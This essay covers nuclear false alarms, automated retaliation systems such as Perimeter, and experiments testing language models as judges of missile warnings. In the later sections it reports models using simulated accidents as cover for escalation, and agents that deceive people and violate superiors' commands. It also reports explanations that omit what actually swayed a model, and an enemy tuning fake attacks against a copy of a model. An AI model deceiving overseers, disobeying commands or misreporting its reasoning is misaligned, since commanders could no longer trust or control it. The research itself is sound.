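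For Petrov, *F* was a possible nuclear war and *M* was mainly the loss of some warning time, because his superiors could still change their minds when radar reported. If *F* was 99 times as large as *M*, he should have confirmed the attack only if he was more than 99 per cent sure it was real. For a captain who thinks a fighter is about to hit his ship, *M* is the loss of his own crew. If he counts that loss as four times as bad as shooting down an unknown aircraft, he should fire once he is more than 20 per cent sure it is attacking. So if both men put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, as Petrov said he did, the captain should fire and Petrov should not confirm.

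The formula leaves out a third option, which is to wait and learn more. Petrov could report a false alarm and keep watching. Rogers waited as the supposed attacker closed from 20 miles to about ten, but he gained little new evidence. The Patriot crew had no time to wait. B-59 shows that people holding the weapon can still judge soundly, though its officers had hours rather than minutes.

These comparisons cannot give a success rate for human judgement, because only correct refusals and mistaken shootdowns become famous.

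An American duty officer judging a missile warning has about as little time as Rogers had, but reports to other people and does not fire weapons. A president would have to make the final decision on whether to launch. By the shortest estimates, the president would have even less time than Rogers had, and would be relying on what advisers said the screens showed.

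## Writing the checks into rules

Some of the checks that officers had improvised later became rules. On 3 June 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent bomber crews to their aircraft because of a false display. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC afterwards told him to compare, "under most conditions", the data coming directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. SAC could not make this comparison for BMEWS data, which it received only through NORAD.

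NORAD also installed a display of the messages it sent to other command posts, which it previously couldn't see, and an alarm that sounds in its own command post whenever a message with missile numbers goes out. The filler message that tested the lines had used the format of an attack message. NORAD changed it to carry only the state of the circuits, so that it no longer contained a missile count that a faulty chip could alter. Engineers also added check codes. The sender calculates a number from the contents of a message, the receiver calculates it again, and a mismatch shows that something changed on the way. A check code cannot reveal an error made before the sender calculated it, so a separate program follows each message through its preparation.

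After simulated data caused the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD was able to test programs at a new computer facility outside Cheyenne Mountain that had no electrical connection to the live system. Training data had already caused a similar false alarm in the Soviet Union. On 13 January 1978, Podvig reports, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode to show it to a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army's command post cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

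Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union apparently began keeping one warning satellite in geostationary orbit the year after Petrov's alarm. In that orbit, the satellite stays above the same point on the equator, over the eastern Atlantic. A cloud that acts like a mirror reflects sunlight in one direction, so it cannot dazzle this satellite and one high above northern Europe at the same time. Engineers also added filters to the hardware and software. But both satellites detect infrared light, so a large fire could register on both.

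In all these cases, somebody wrote the rule after an alarm had revealed the cause. Coding the four cues for alarms that have not happened yet is harder.

### The cues as code

The table shows one way to turn each cue into a program.

| Cue | Input | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree | Each sensor's report, and whether it is working | Count votes, for example two out of three | Warning confirmed or not |
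| Expected confirmation does not arrive | Reported launch time; each sensor's coverage and condition | Once a sign is overdue on a working sensor, lower the odds of an attack | Odds that fall at set times |
| The system is new | Time in service, false alarms, repairs | Assume a high false-alarm rate and lower it as clean time builds up | The odds to start from when an alarm sounds |
| The attack makes no sense | Number of missiles, launch sites, targets, political facts | Flag any attack that no planner would choose | Warning marked as implausible |

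Voting is the simplest check to write as a rule. Suppose three independent sensors each detect 95 per cent of real attacks and each give a false alarm on 5 per cent of quiet occasions, when there is no attack. If one vote is enough, the system misses almost no attacks but raises a false alarm on 14 per cent of quiet occasions. If all three must agree, it raises a false alarm on only one in 8,000 quiet occasions but misses 14 per cent of attacks. Requiring two votes is a good compromise, since the system then detects 99.3 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.7 per cent of quiet occasions.

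The rule fails against a common-cause failure, in which one event, such as the solar storm of May 1967, disrupts several sensors at once. The program cannot detect this from the votes, because three sensors with the same fault vote the same way as three sensors that are right.

Timers are more powerful, as the June 1980 false alarm shows. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructed that night from declassified records. According to one, the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which "had already impacted". A program that compared predicted impacts with reports of nuclear explosions would have rejected this part of the alarm immediately.

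But like a waiting officer, a timer needs a launch time to count from and proof that the silent sensor is still working. The programmer must also decide what silence means. In the American Minuteman force, Blair writes, one two-person crew can vote to launch all fifty missiles in its squadron. A timer then runs for at least thirty minutes, and the missiles launch unless one of the other four crews vetoes the launch. Silence from those crews counts as permission, presumably because they may be dead.

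A reliability figure depends on a record of past errors. By the rule of three, a program that expected one attack in a century would start from odds of 1 to 300 that an alarm was real if it sounded after one clean year, and 1 to 30 after ten. No such program could have worked in 1980, because NORAD had kept no record of errors inside its computers. Podvig notes that on 28 May, six days before the first alert, a display at SAC showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds, and one at the alternate command post in Maryland showed 9,000. Nobody called a conference. NORAD began a technical investigation, but the officers on duty on 3 June had no reliability figure that had been lowered after these errors.

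Three days later, on 6 June, NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error, and SAC sent its crews to start their engines again. Podvig thinks that by then somebody should have hesitated. A program that lowered its rating of the warning system after every false alarm would have introduced that hesitation automatically, although it would also have made a real attack that day harder to recognise. Repairs would complicate such a program too. NORAD switched that day to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and a strict rule would have restarted the count and given the backup the lowest rating in its first weeks of duty.

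An upper limit on attack size is easy to code. The 9,000 missiles reported on 28 May were more than the Soviet Union had, so a program could have rejected the report. It could not have rejected the reports of 2,020 missiles, or of 2,200 in November 1979, on that basis. At the lower end, a rule that rejected any attack of fewer than ten missiles would have dismissed Petrov's five, but also a real strike of five missiles on Moscow's command posts. It would then accept the warning at the tenth missile, although the tenth adds little to the evidence of the first nine. The designer can avoid this sudden jump by gradually lowering the odds of a real attack as the number of missiles falls, but needs to know how often real attacks of each size would happen, which depends on what the attacker wants.

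### Khrushchev's whereabouts

A designer who wants to code this cue properly therefore has to code motive. The Soviet Union tried something similar. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. The paper cites a 1990 report by the US president's intelligence advisory board, which found that Soviet officials had fed the program selected data that mostly confirmed what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The program's assessments therefore reflected a judgement the officials had already made, and this bias contributed to the Soviet alarm over Able Archer, a NATO exercise in the autumn of 1983.

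Even with honest inputs, programmers could not list in advance every fact that bears on motive. The other three cues are easier to write into rules because a country knows how many sensors it has, physics fixes when a missile should appear on each one, and staff can log every false alarm. If Air Marshal Slemon really asked where Khrushchev was during the Thule alarm of October 1960, a programmer could have added his question to the rules afterwards. The program would then lower the odds of an attack if the Soviet leader was in the country supposedly under attack, but that rule would have been useful only on that one day.

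The useful fact was different in other alarms. In May 1967 it was a forecaster's remark about sunspots at the morning briefing, and in January 1995 it was a letter from Norway that never reached the radar crew. On 6 June 1980 it was that NORAD's own engineers were trying to reproduce the fault. When Soviet officers received the alarm about China in 1978, it was that a party official was visiting a radar site that day, which nobody would have thought to include in a list of checks for nuclear warnings.

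Each fact also needs exceptions. To allow for a coup in Moscow, the programmer would have to list the signs of one and find a way to tell whether those signs are reliable. He has to stop the list somewhere, and judging the next alarm correctly may depend on a fact he left out, whereas a person can recognise that a fact matters without having listed it beforehand.

### Checklists for every scenario

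Hart and Goldwater found the same problem in the procedures that people followed. They thought checklists would be very useful in a real attack, when officers under great pressure would need steps worked out calmly in advance. But they asked whether anyone could write checklists for "every possible scenario", and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using sound judgement. They left both questions open.

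The alarm of 3 June 1980 suggests that the balance was poor. According to Podvig's timeline, NORAD gave an all-clear about three minutes after the first false missiles appeared at SAC. Eleven minutes later the Pentagon's duty officer opened a Missile Display Conference, and ten minutes after that he raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference, although NORAD had by then assessed the data as false. The incident ended 33 minutes after it began. Hart and Goldwater explained the second conference as a way of closing the incident. Podvig calls this "way too generous" and sees no good reason for holding either conference. His timeline combines documents that disagree about some of the times. False numbers were also still appearing on the screens, so the officers had more to explain than the all-clear suggests. But they gave great weight to a display of random numbers even though they had direct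 sensor data showing no attack.

Podvig thinks it might have helped if the checklist had included an option such as "I don't trust this thing and have no idea why it behaves like this". The officers apparently did not feel free to invent one.

### Declining to decide

An automated system can decline to decide and pass the case to someone else, which engineers call abstention. This is a general version of an officer's thought that something does not fit. A designer cannot list every innocent cause of a warning, but can still write a program that recognises when the data match none of the causes on the list.

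Comparing the odds of an attack with the odds of a false alarm is not enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when an alarm sounds, a program puts the chance of an attack at 1 per cent and of a known fault at 99 per cent. The pattern on the screen is rare under either explanation, appearing in one real attack in 10,000 and one known fault in a million. The program combines these figures and puts the chance of an attack at about 50 per cent.

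Both explanations fit the data very badly, though, and the odds between them do not show this. Suppose the designer moves 1 per cent of the probability from the known faults to causes that are not on the list, and that such a cause would produce a pattern this strange one time in 1,000. The chance of an attack then falls to about 8 per cent, and that of an unlisted cause rises to about 83 per cent. The sensible output is a request for somebody to look, rather than "attack" or "false alarm".

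The weakness is the figure for unlisted causes, which nobody can measure. If the designer sets it too low, it has no effect, and if he sets it too high, the program forwards every odd reading, and sensors produce thousands of them a year. A real attack might look odd too, since no warning system has ever recorded one.

When a system abstains, someone else must also be available to take the case. Usually that is the next level up, but Podvig warns that calling a higher command post may settle nothing if the people there also don't know how the computer produced the screen. A duty officer's superiors normally have less time than he does and know less about the equipment. In 1967 the solar forecasters were the people who could help. A system that abstains should perhaps send the case to people with different data before sending it up the chain of command.

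Passing a case on takes time, and not every crew can wait. Blair describes a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s which found that hackers could take over a main radio transmitter that sent launch orders to Trident submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. This is a written rule for abstaining when an order does not fit the situation, very close to what Captain Bassett is supposed to have done on Okinawa. The Air Force did not give the rule to its Minuteman crews because it feared they would lose their missiles if they delayed during a surprise attack. Minuteman silos are at known locations, so their crews may not have time to question an order as a submarine crew hidden at sea can.

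If the people who should receive the case may be dead, the designer has to choose beforehand what the system does when nobody answers.

### Perimeter's conditions

The Soviet Union faced this choice when it built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to make sure that its missiles could retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. It was an automated system with plausibility checks built in. Most accounts agree on the outline:

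1. Somebody in authority switches the system on in advance. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, writes that the General Staff sends a message to a special radio station, containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. In Podvig's account, the political leadership must first authorise the preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible.
2. The system looks for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Schwartz and Horowitz list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors.
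3. It tests the communication lines to the General Staff. If they still work, and some time passes with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down and leaves the decision to the leaders. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, whom The National Interest's *Dead Hand* quotes, put the wait at between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. If the lines are dead, authority to launch passes to a crew in a protected bunker.
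5. Command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order. The missiles that receive it fire without any action by their own crews.

Because people must switch the system on in advance, a false signal in an ordinary week has no effect. They must first decide that war is likely, which in effect sets the prior odds. The system must then detect explosions, the strongest corroboration there is. Testing the lines and waiting guards against acting on a single accidental explosion that leaves the government unharmed.

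The conditions are not independent, however, because one nuclear accident near the General Staff's command post could both set off the sensors and cut the communication lines. The system could detect that Moscow had been hit, but none of the published conditions concerns who fired, so the officials who switched it on would already have had to choose the enemy.

The rockets are well documented. Blair writes that American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The first, from the Kapustin Yar test site, carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. It relayed a launch order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which flew from its silo to the test range on Kamchatka.

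Writers disagree about what was left for the crew to do. Blair, who had interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, wrote that it needed only a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Thompson (2009), in Wired, described a person who could still decide not to fire, but who would be alone in a bunker with a checklist and every sign that his country had just been destroyed. He asked Valery Yarynich, the Soviet command specialist, what he would do there, and Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

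Podvig regards Perimeter as one of several communication systems for delivering a launch order, and treats the automatic arrangement known as Dead Hand as a separate question. He says nobody outside knows how much freedom the crew of a reserve command post would have had. Soviet documents from the 1980s mention a proposal to let the system fire automatically once all the conditions were met. Under the proposal, this mode would be used only during a crisis, and the adversary would be told when it was on. The idea did not win enough support among the leaders, and according to the documents the system never operated that way.

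Soviet documents are better evidence than interviews of whether the automatic mode was ever in use, so Podvig's account is stronger. The documents do not settle what an officer in the bunker could have refused to do. Blair and Thompson may also disagree less than they seem to, since a soldier who follows a checklist to the end differs little from a mechanical switch. The capability still exists. Victor Khalin, a retired Russian major general who helped upgrade a reserve command post inside a mountain in the Urals after 2005, has written that it can work in both an "automated" and an "automatic" mode.

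The United States had a less automated version. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, senior American commanders had standing authority to order retaliation under much the same conditions, if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

### Every check as a loophole

Some strategists object to building any checks into such a system. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it, and after a devastating attack the surviving leaders might see no point in killing millions more people. A machine would retaliate anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling compared this kind of contest to the game of chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver knows he can no longer swerve. On this view,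 checks weaken the threat because they could stop the machine from retaliating. An enemy who knows the conditions for retaliation can hope to attack without meeting all of them, and an enemy who doesn't know them can still hope that one won't be met.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the idea to its extreme in 1960. He imagined a computer connected to enough nuclear bombs to destroy the Earth. It would set them off automatically if the Soviet Union attacked, and nobody could stop it. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, Air Force Magazine's 2014 excerpt, makes clear that he meant to dramatise how absurd he found the prevailing view of nuclear war. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a less extreme proposal in a 2019 article that Schwartz and Horowitz discuss. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave so little time to respond that the United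 States may need an automated response system of its own.

The subtitle of Kahn's excerpt also gives the usual reply, that a deterrent should "Not Look or Be Too Dangerous". A threat that a false alarm can set off endangers the country that makes it. If an attacker would lose 100 times as much from retaliation as it could gain by attacking, it should hold back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. Checks that lower this chance from 99 to 80 per cent would not change its decision. If the same checks cut the risk of a mistaken launch from once in 100 years to once in 10,000, they make the country much safer with almost no loss of deterrence.

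Soviet behaviour fits this reply better than the objection. A threat deters only an enemy who has heard of it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Thompson says that Soviet officials were secretive by habit and feared that the United States might disable the system, but in a passage reproduced in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) he adds that they "also built the system to deter themselves". A leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire at the first warning. The checks help with this, because he can switch the system on and wait to see whether anything explodes.

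The objection is stronger where the stakes are lower. Few people would believe that a leader would start a nuclear war over a small piece of foreign territory, so a threat that depends on a human decision seems unlikely to be carried out. An automatic threat might seem likely enough to make an opponent back down.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this case with three survey experiments in Britain, after registering their predictions. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read one of two versions of an explicit nuclear threat. In one, Putin would give the order himself. In the other, Russian artificial intelligence would launch at least one nuclear weapon as soon as warning systems detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft. The table compares the automated threat with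 the human one.

| Respondents | Belief that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross it | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, against 11 per cent | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Slightly lower, but possibly by chance | Higher |
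| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No clear difference (about 39 per cent in both cases) | 9 points lower | No clear difference |

Members of parliament thought the computer was no more likely to fire than Putin, but they were less willing to provoke it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less certain of their estimate, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought backing down from one would be easier to explain to voters. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

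These results support the objection only in part. They concern a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion, whereas Perimeter would have answered a nuclear attack. The surveys also did not compare versions of the machine with more or fewer checks, so the claim that each check weakens the threat remains untested. The closest evidence comes from a change of wording. The first survey told people that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, and the second left this out because a real system might allow somebody to override it. As the objection predicts, the effect on willingness to cross the line was no longer distinguishable from chance in the second survey. But the two surveys took place five months apart with different people, which could also explain the change.

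Schwartz and Horowitz point out that the public's fear of accidents might put a government off building such a system, but might equally make that government's threats more frightening to others. They do not recommend that any country build one, and suggest international agreements to limit automation in nuclear command. They list China, France, Britain and the United States as having already made commitments of this kind, but not Russia, which inherited Perimeter.

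## AI models as judges of a warning

A programmer who turns the officers' checks into fixed rules has to know beforehand which facts will matter. Engineers train a large language model on enormous amounts of text, first to predict how a passage continues and then to follow instructions. The model can use documents that nobody has sorted into categories, so nobody has to list the relevant facts in advance. Given the radar track of January 1995 and Norway's letter about a research rocket, a present-day model could connect the two without any rule about research rockets. But the letter never reached the radar crew, so a model given only the crew's information could not have used it either.

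To judge warnings well, a model would have to connect such facts, reach the same judgement when somebody rewords the question or the pressure rises, and make a choice that follows from its argument.

### What the experiments asked

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented countries in wargames. Most of the models escalated, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. Laboratories have since replaced those models, and later experiments are larger. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set three models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. *Nuclear Deployed* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, in situations where being helpful conflicted with avoiding a catastrophe. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to advise a country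 that could destroy a defenceless rival. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave models 151 policy scenarios as multiple-choice questions.

These experiments mainly test decisions about what to do in a crisis, whereas Petrov had to judge whether a warning was true. Tao's article *AI-nuclear integration* comes closer to his situation. It summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested people as well as models, though the models are now several generations old.

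| Study | Models | What they had to decide | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Whether to strike first when an AI adviser warns of an attack but the other data look calm | 60 model runs, 113 people |
| Xu and colleagues | 12 models | Whether to take a catastrophic action while carrying out a task | 14,400 simulations |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | A step each turn on a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war | 21 games, 329 turns |
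| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whether to launch at a rival that cannot strike back | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | How far to escalate, and three other kinds of nuclear policy choice | About 380,000 answers |

One strategy game did include a launch warning. In *Age of LLM* (2026), the warning appears only if a player can see an enemy missile silo at that moment. It never appeared in 46 games that ended with a nuclear launch, so the game did not show how models respond to a warning.

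### Producing the argument

In each turn of Payne's games, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning this way. Much of it, like Petrov's reasoning, concerned what the other side wanted and which move would serve that aim. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's move by an average of 85 points on a ladder that ran up to 1,000. In one game, Claude reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for the start of a first strike, and chose to de-escalate.

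Payne also built in accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games. To the opponent, an accident was like a real missile fired by mistake. Payne reports that opponents could not tell accidents from deliberate moves, but they had little evidence to judge by, because the game gave them no second sensor to check. In some games the model whose move had been changed exploited the accident. Claude's reasoning described one as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, and GPT-5.2's described another as a chance to seem unpredictable.

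So models can write arguments much like the officers', and they can also write the arguments of someone who benefits from a misunderstanding.

### The same question, a different answer

Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the answer options and using a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of these questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers did not test human experts, who might be no more consistent. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

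The researchers added a few sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or strike then rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM. The other five models' answers did not change significantly. Messages in a real crisis would contain many such sentences.

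Touchent found larger effects. In one version of the scenario, the country asking for advice was already winning and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched anyway in 40 per cent of the runs in English, but in none of those in Japanese. When the English prompt also told the model to reason in English, the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. When it told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. The facts of the scenario were the same throughout.

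Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. This is less alarming than it would otherwise be, because Touchent designed the game so that launching always won, and presented it as a board game since several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. The swings are more relevant to missile warning, because a warning centre that used a language model would have to choose some wording for its instructions, and that wording would in effect become part of the alert criteria.

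Time pressure changed GPT-5.2 more than the other models in Payne's games. Its highest step in a game was typically 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline and 900 (beyond threatening strategic strikes) with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without, so other features of the scenarios may explain part of the change.

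The deadlines also differed from Petrov's. A model that was losing on the last turn would lose for good if it waited, whereas Petrov could get better evidence by waiting. The games more closely match the situation of a leader who believes that an attack will destroy the country's missiles in their silos within minutes.

### Whether the choice follows from the argument

In one game against a copy of itself, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and on the same turn it moved up to threatening strategic nuclear strikes. This need not be a contradiction, because a person can also recognise a risk and accept it. But a commander who saw only the reasoning might have expected caution.

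Touchent compared Claude's reasoning with its decisions in 30 English runs of the scenario in which the country was already winning. Claude launched in one of the 13 runs where its reasoning contained words such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the other 17. Moral argument, when it appeared, usually went with restraint, but Touchent notes that this does not show which caused the other, since the model generates its reasoning and its decision together.

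Xu and colleagues found that agents could take catastrophic actions and deceive people without deliberate prompting, and could violate instructions and commands from superiors. Better reasoning often made these behaviours more likely. The officers in the nuclear false alarms also sometimes departed from their instructions, but by holding back. A government that wanted to let a model set aside the rules as an officer might would need evidence that the model would do so only to hold back.

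How often models choose nuclear weapons depends heavily on the design of the experiment. In Payne's tournament, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same figure for nuclear threats and signals, which are milder. All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the tournament. The accident program caused two of these wars by making GPT-5.2's choices more escalatory, and Gemini chose the third. No model chose even a small concession.

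In Jensen and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, by contrast, every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Payne's models were playing to win over many turns, with tactical weapons halfway up the escalation ladder, whereas these models answered single questions that offered "no escalation" as an option. Neither figure is an estimate of how often a model would recommend firing after a missile warning.

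### An adviser that contradicts the data

Tao's participants worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of an attack and decide whether to strike first. Some also saw an assessment that they believed an AI had written. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators looked calm, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. This conflict was similar to the one Petrov faced when his computer and his operators disagreed.

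In the fifth crisis, 3 of the 34 people with no AI adviser launched (8.8 per cent), compared with 11 of the 35 whose adviser had performed well in the first four (31.4 per cent). Both groups were small.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took the same test as the human participants, ten times in each condition. Without the adviser, neither model launched in the fifth crisis, so they read the calm indicators at least as well as the people did. With an adviser that seemed reliable, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence, because a gap as large as four against none would turn up about 9 per cent of the time even if the adviser made no difference.

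In five of GPT-3.5's nine launches, its explanation left out the adviser and described the indicators themselves as dangerous. A superior who checks a model's stated reasons learns little if those reasons omit what changed its answer.

Most participants in the experiment also had no relevant expertise, so they may have been inclined to follow any confident assessment, whether or not it came from a machine. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and the experiment therefore cannot rule this out.

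### Has the model read the answer?

Testing a newer model with a description of a night like Petrov's may show only that it can reproduce the known outcome, because accounts of that night are all over the internet and models have learned from them. Details such as five missiles, a new satellite system and an officer with a telephone may be enough to make the model report a false alarm.

The test needs a second version in which the attack is real, with the same bunker and siren but hundreds of missiles, bright trails on the monitors and, a quarter of an hour later, tracks on the radar. Suppose a model answers "false alarm" in 98 per cent of runs on the first version and 95 per cent on the second. Its score on the first version looks excellent, but a commander learns almost nothing from the answer, because the model gives it almost as often when the attack is real. If the model answered "false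 alarm" in only 10 per cent of runs on the second version, hearing it would cut the odds of an attack to about a tenth of what they were.

A tester can also put the same pattern of evidence in an unfamiliar setting. At a chemical plant, a newly installed detector might indicate a small gas leak while the older detectors beside it show nothing. If the model reasons well about the bunker but badly about the plant, its familiarity with the bunker story probably helped.

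Jensen and colleagues took a step towards this by rewriting their source material so that it no longer described a particular historical case. But none of the experiments in the table measured how much the Petrov story influenced the models' answers.

Searching a model's reasoning for Petrov's name also would not settle whether his story influenced its decision. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about the atomic bombings made models more restrained when they reasoned in Japanese. If so, a large body of text influenced their decisions even though their reasoning never mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki.

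A model's training data may also bias it towards one answer. A model trained on a record containing only false alarms could dismiss every warning. Cold War strategic literature may have the opposite effect. Payne suggests that one possible reason his models used tactical nuclear weapons so readily is that this literature treats them as usable.

Officers study past alarms too, so a model's knowledge of them is not a fault in itself. But the next alarm may have a cause that nobody has written about.

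### One model at every post

People with different training, data and temperaments assessed Cold War warnings. On 3 June 1980, NORAD's staff and SAC's duty officer reacted differently to the same false alarm. A government could now install the same model at the warning centre, at the higher command post and beside the president. Any systematic error in that model would occur at all three.

If each post wrongly accepts one false alarm in ten, and the posts err independently, only one false alarm in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each post's errors come from the shared model, about one in 20 gets past all three. This is a common-cause failure, like the solar storm that disturbed three radars at once. A president would find it hard to spot, because three posts in agreement might look like strong corroboration.

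The repeated questions showed that copies of a model do not always give the same answer. Random errors are fairly easy to reduce. If a model errs at random in one run out of ten, a majority vote of five runs will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the model misreads a particular kind of alarm every time, all five runs will be wrong, and their unanimous answer will look more convincing than a single one.

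Tao recommends using several AI advisers trained on different data, running them separately, and never feeding one adviser's output into another. However, models from different companies may not differ enough. When Jensen and colleagues compared eight models in pairs, 27 of the 28 pairs gave significantly different answers on escalation, but none did on whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons. Even on escalation, a difference in average answers does not show that two models would be wrong about different alarms, which is what independence requires.

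People also share errors, for instance when they have all rehearsed the same war exercises. Using copies of one model has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct every copy at once, while retraining hundreds of officers takes much longer. But after each correction, the model's track record has to start again. Laboratories replace their models within months, while nuclear systems stay in service for decades. According to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, STRATCOM's commander, Correll, said current decisions about requirements would serve the country for the next 50 to 70 years.

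### Surprises and deception

A language model might handle a cause its designers did not foresee better than a fixed program would. Given the sun's position, the cloud cover and the satellite's line of sight, it might have identified the cause of the 1983 false alarm over Malmstrom. But it might also have assigned the signal to the nearest familiar category, as the equipment at Thule did when it classified echoes from the moon as missiles.

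Deliberate deception is a harder problem, because a model that reads open-ended context gives an enemy more ways to mislead it. An enemy can write or plant news reports, intercepted messages and diplomatic notes, which are much easier to fake than the infrared signal of a rocket engine. An enemy with a copy of the model, or of a similar one that anyone can download, could also vary the details of a simulated attack thousands of times until the model classified it as a false alarm, which nobody could have done with Petrov.

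### The case for AI in the warning chain

American command posts took half an hour to resolve the false alarm of 3 June 1980. Software could do most of the checking in seconds by comparing every display with the raw sensor data, the notices of planned launches, the solar forecast and the exercise calendar.

If such a filter removed nine in ten false alarms and one in 100 real attacks, a system with three serious false alarms a year would have about one every three years, and the odds that a remaining alarm was real would be about ten times higher. But officers would get much less practice in rejecting false alarms, and they would learn of one attack in 100 only from some other source.

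The case for using AI is stronger before a crisis. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, argues for using AI simulations to test ideas about deterrence across many scenarios while leaving nuclear decisions to people. If a simulation gives a misleading result, an analyst has time to find the mistake.

Whether AI gives people more time during an alarm depends on what commanders do with the minutes it saves. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons Ahead*, reports a warning from a New York forum that AI in defence systems could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) similarly argues that faster processing allows faster operations, which may weaken human oversight of both the decisions and the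 plans behind them. If a warning centre finishes its checks three minutes earlier, the president could have three more minutes to think, or military planners could demand a decision three minutes sooner, especially if they believe the other side has done the same.

The United States has not made public how much AI already contributes to its missile warning. The Arms Control Association quotes STRATCOM's commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help analyse and interpret large streams of data. In that statement, the commander did not say that software decides whether an attack is real. But even a program that only selects which signals an analyst sees will affect what the analyst believes.

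### What governments have promised

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said "in some form" that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They include the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz did not include Russia a year earlier, so the total depends partly on what counts as a commitment. The table lists the main American and international statements and what each covers.

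| Date | Who | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | Keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | The US Congress, in its annual defence act | A policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action |
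| Late 2025 | The United Nations General Assembly | A non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which calls for human control |
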